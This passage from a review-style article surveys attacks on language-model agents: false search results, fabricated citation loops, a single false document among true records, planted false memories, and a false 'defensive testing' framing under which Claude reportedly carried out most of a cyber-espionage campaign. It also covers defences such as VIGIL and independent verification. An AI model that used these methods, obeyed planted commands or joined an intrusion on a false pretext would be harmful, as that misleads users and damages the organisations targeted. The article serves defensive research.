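SWAAP's attacker accounts for a residual filter, but Hu and colleagues did not test defences designed specifically against SWAAP. One possible defence is to fine-tune several networks from different starting weights, as Ye and colleagues suggested, and distrust plans on which the networks disagree. Poison aimed at one network's gradients might affect the others less, but an attacker who knew about the other networks could target them all together.

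A defender against TrojanWorld could regularly clear the agent's memory, which should shorten the effect in DreamerV3 but would also erase useful information. Huang and colleagues did not test this defense, nor did they test an attacker who retrains the model to survive pruning. Rathbun and colleagues recommend training world models on attacked inputs and checking generated videos against the instructions. They did not try the training, and they found a simple version of the video check unreliable.

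## What happens when a language-model agent is shown a false world?

An attacker can mislead a language-model agent without changing its training data or weights. In such an agent, a language model reads a running record of text and chooses the next action, such as a web search or a database query. A program adds the result to the record before the model chooses again. The record also holds the user's request, retrieved documents and notes saved from earlier sessions. The agent's model of its environment comes from this text and from its training. The agent doesn't score candidate environment models with an explicit formula, such as least squares or Bayes' rule, so researchers have to infer from its answers and actions which one it has accepted.

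Much of the research on attacking language-model agents concerns prompt injection, in which the attacker hides a command in text the agent will read, such as an order to forward the user's email. An attacker can also mislead an agent with a false fact. If a sales tool reports the correct top revenue but attributes it to the wrong store, the agent can follow the user's instructions faithfully and still give the wrong answer. A filter for hidden commands would not catch this, because the tool's output contains no command.

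### False search results

In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five agents more than 11,000 times, using a program that intercepted and altered the output of each agent's tools. In the first attack, the agent searched for evidence on a factual claim and judged whether the claim was true. The attacker made one, three or five of the ten search results false.

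Without an attack, 7.9% of verdicts were wrong. The share rose to 40.2% when 10% of the results were false, to 55.8% at 30%, and to 57.9% at 50%. These figures exclude runs in which the agent declined to give a verdict.

A single false result caused most of the damage. Search results are not interchangeable, so nine honest ones may not outweigh one forgery, as nine honest readings usually would under robust testing. If most of the honest results contain little about the exact claim, the false one may be the agent's only direct evidence.

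False passages in a neutral news style misled agents more often (54.8%) than formal ones with citations (42.4%) or informal rumours (36.9%). Zhan and colleagues also report that agents rejected true claims about twice as often when the wording was cautious, at 14.5% (about 10 of 69 verdicts) against 6.8% (about 5 of 73). With so few errors, chance could explain the difference.

### Fabricated citation loops

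In the second attack, the agent reviewed the literature on a topic by following references through a collection of 9,878 real papers. The attacker added fake papers that cited one another in loops of two, three or five steps. The agent could waste its ten tool calls by following these references, even if it believed nothing false.

Agents entered these traps in 59% of runs, and then spent about 55% of their steps on fake papers. They returned to the fake papers two or more times in fewer than 1% of runs, although Zhan and colleagues describe the result as a collapse into infinite loops. More often, agents stopped after one return or accepted a fake paper as a source without looping. The main harm was therefore wasted effort and invented references in the final review.

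The table compares the two attacks. The last column counts only runs in which the agent fetched at least one paper and followed its references at least once.

| Agent | Wrong verdicts, half the results false | Entered a trap, all runs | Entered a trap, runs that used the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 25.3% | 50.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 55.3% | 5.6% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 94.6% | 99.0% |
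| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | 74.7% | 95.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.2% | 96.1% | 98.0% |

In the third column, Llama-3 looks almost immune to the traps, but it hardly used its tools. Only 8 of its 450 runs qualified for the last column, and it entered a trap in 7 of them. Zhan and colleagues sensibly advise treating such an agent as untested.

They conclude that resisting one attack does not predict resisting the other. They trained a classifier on each attack to predict from the features of a run whether the attack would succeed, then tested it on the other attack. The scores were 0.55 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They explain that false search results exploit how an agent judges wording, whereas citation loops exploit how readily it follows links, so an agent could be sceptical of what it reads and still follow every reference.

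However, the rankings in the table look somewhat related. Excluding Llama-3, Claude did best against both attacks and Qwen did worst. An agent that does well against one attack may not do well against the other, but five agents are too few to establish that the two kinds of resistance are independent.

All five models date from 2024. Zhan and colleagues repeated both attacks on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models from late 2025 and early 2026, with 100 scenarios each. When half the search results were false, the newer models averaged 42.5% wrong verdicts, down from 58% for the older ones. The newer agents entered 72.7% of the traps, the same as the average for the four older agents that regularly used their tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest share of wrong verdicts, 26.3%, but entered 58% of the traps.

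### One false document among true records

Newer models do much worse when a false document offers a shortcut to an answer. *DRNOISE* (2026) sets 100 questions that an agent can answer only by combining several records. One question asks which supplier held a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records lead to the right supplier, but the attacker adds one ordinary-looking trade article that names a different supplier outright.

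| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

GPT-5.4 also searched less when shown the false document, averaging 4.5 searches per question instead of 7.1. The number of runs that found a complete set of records fell from 45 to 16 out of 100. The document sustained a false belief by reducing the evidence that could have ruled it out, much as an attacker does by removing excitation from a physical system.

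A simple model in *DRNOISE* shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose the agent needs m more searches to refute the false answer, and before each one it stops with probability s. It then gives the false answer with probability

1 − (1 − s)^m

With s = 0.2 and m = 5, this is about 67%. Allowing more searches does not help an agent that has already stopped.

When GPT-5.4 received every record at once, along with the false document, it usually resolved the conflict, answering 91 of 100 questions correctly. In the search task, a general instruction to verify what it retrieved raised its score only from 12 to 28. An instruction to check summaries against the underlying records raised it to 67, but the designers wrote that instruction specifically for this attack.

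Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, found a similar weakness in agents that write long research reports. Without an attack, no report endorsed the attacker's false conclusion, but 54.7% did when the attacker added one false document. The document's timing mattered more than its position in the search results. A document introduced just before the agent wrote its report succeeded 85.5% of the time, compared with 40.5% for one present from the start, probably because the agent could still find contrary evidence after seeing the early document.

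The most effective style also differed between studies. Documents that looked like academic papers were the most persuasive in Zhu and colleagues' tests, while neutral news prose worked best in Zhan and colleagues'. In *DRNOISE*, presenting the false claim as an official audit was no more effective than presenting it as a trade article, though an anonymous forum post fooled the agent less often. Trusting prestigious-looking sources therefore gives an agent little protection, since the attacker can choose how to present the claim.

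Zhu and colleagues point out that five models, checking the false documents on their own, recognised every one as false. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they had revised or discarded any document that even one of the five accepted.

### False memories

Many assistants save facts about the user and reload them in later sessions. If a document leads an assistant to save a false entry, that entry can affect decisions long afterward, when the assistant can no longer inspect the document.

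In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tracked false memory entries from when they were planted to when they were used. The attacker uses a hidden command to try to get the assistant to save a false fact, such as that the user prefers a certain brand. When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of false entries about preferences and beliefs and 91.5% of those meant to influence later actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% and 6.5%.

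A separate program that selected memories retrieved the saved false entries for 90–98% of requests on a related subject but only 3–18% of unrelated requests. In agent tasks on a related subject, a retrieved entry changed what the agent did in 60–89% of cases, depending on the model. When saving, retrieval and action were all counted, the attack succeeded in 3–66% of these tasks. The range is wide mainly because some models rarely saved the false entry.

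Warnings in the assistant's standing instructions helped, but not reliably. An optimised warning cut the share of false preferences and beliefs saved by Kimi-K2.6 to 6.2%, but the share rose to 64.6% when the attacker redesigned the hidden command to account for the warning.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that attacks on memory succeeded about half the time on average across two agents, and that existing defences against prompt injection did not solve the problem. One reason is that agents retrieve saved entries without checking where they came from. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026) found that all five memory systems they tested were vulnerable, although their benchmark deals more with saved commands than with false facts.

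### A false account of the task

An attacker can also leave every tool output accurate and lie about the purpose of the agent's work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real case involving the company's model, Claude. *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the intruders presented the work as defensive testing by a security firm. The operation targeted about 30 organisations, and Claude carried out 80–90% of it on its own.

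Observing the target more closely may not expose this kind of lie, because an authorised test and a real intrusion can involve the same machines, weaknesses and responses. The agent's observations of the network then fit both accounts equally well, just as a transition from a state of 0 fits every value of *a* in the scalar system. To tell them apart, the agent needs evidence from elsewhere, such as confirmation from the network's owner through a channel that the person giving the instructions does not control. The Anthropic case shows that a false account can work, but one incident is not enough to estimate how often models accept one.

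### Checking before acting

In *VIGIL*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a four-step system in which an agent checks each planned action before carrying it out.

1. It derives limits on acceptable actions from the user's request alone, before reading any text from tools.
2. It rewrites tool descriptions and outputs to remove commands but keep their factual content.
3. It drafts several possible sequences of actions without executing them.
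4. It carries out only a sequence that respects the limits and helps to fulfil the request.

With Qwen3-max, VIGIL reduced the success rate of attacks through tools from 73.8% to 8.1%. But it was built for injected commands, and it checks whether actions fit the user's request without checking whether a tool's claims are true. If a tool names the wrong store, reporting that store still fits the user's request. Of the five attacks Lin and colleagues tried, the closest to a false fact was a misleading description that made a malicious tool look more useful than other tools. VIGIL did worst against this attack, which still succeeded in 24% of cases with Qwen3-max and 38% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

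Checking facts requires evidence that the attacker has not altered. Tao and Yin (2026) tested this in *When Tools Silently Lie* by changing the output of data-analysis tools while leaving the underlying tables intact. In a controlled experiment, an agent first received false data on 24 questions, then tried each question twice more. When the tool returned correct data, the agent got the right answer in 48 of 48 attempts by starting afresh and in 47 of 48 by reviewing its earlier work. When the tool still returned false data, both methods failed every time.

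The evidence produced by checking mattered more than the instruction to check. In a larger test where the attacker altered only the first relevant tool output, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 89% of 118 tasks correctly in a single attempt and 100% when it redid each task from the beginning. Explicit instructions to check showed no clear advantage over redoing the task. Redoing the task does not give the same protection if the attacker can also alter later outputs.

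Agreement among sources is weak evidence for the same reason. Suppose three independent sources each have a 10% chance of giving a particular false answer. All three would give it one time in a thousand. But if there is a 5% chance that one attacker controls all three and wants to promote that answer, they will agree on it at least 5% of the time when it is false. Their agreement can then multiply the odds that the answer is true by at most 20, and adding more sources under the same control does not raise that limit.

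Adding more false documents that supported the same conclusion made little difference to most of the research agents that Zhu and colleagues tested, because one was usually enough to mislead them. Gemini Deep Research was an exception, adopting the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one false document and 54% with three.

Zhu and colleagues also tried having a second agent check each claim in the finished report. Across three models, this lowered the rate of false conclusions from 60–76% to 20–58%. The second agent searched the same collection as the first, including the false documents, so it could accept them too. For one model, combining this check with an instruction to verify evidence during the research left the rate at 62%, higher than with either defence alone.

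A better check would use a source that the attacker cannot reach, which serves the same purpose as a trusted sensor in a physical system. Different websites or tools are not enough if they draw on the same altered database. The agent also has to search long enough to find the contrary evidence and then use it. In some *DRNOISE* runs, the agent retrieved a record refuting the false answer but still gave that answer.

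Indiscriminate suspicion makes agents less useful. Zhan and colleagues tried filtering out unusual text and telling agents to scrutinise tool outputs. These defences stopped the citation traps, but false search results still succeeded 14–22% of the time. The share of honest tasks that agents completed also fell, from 83% to between 48% and 58%. An agent could limit this loss by reserving independent checks for claims that would change its decision and for actions it cannot undo.
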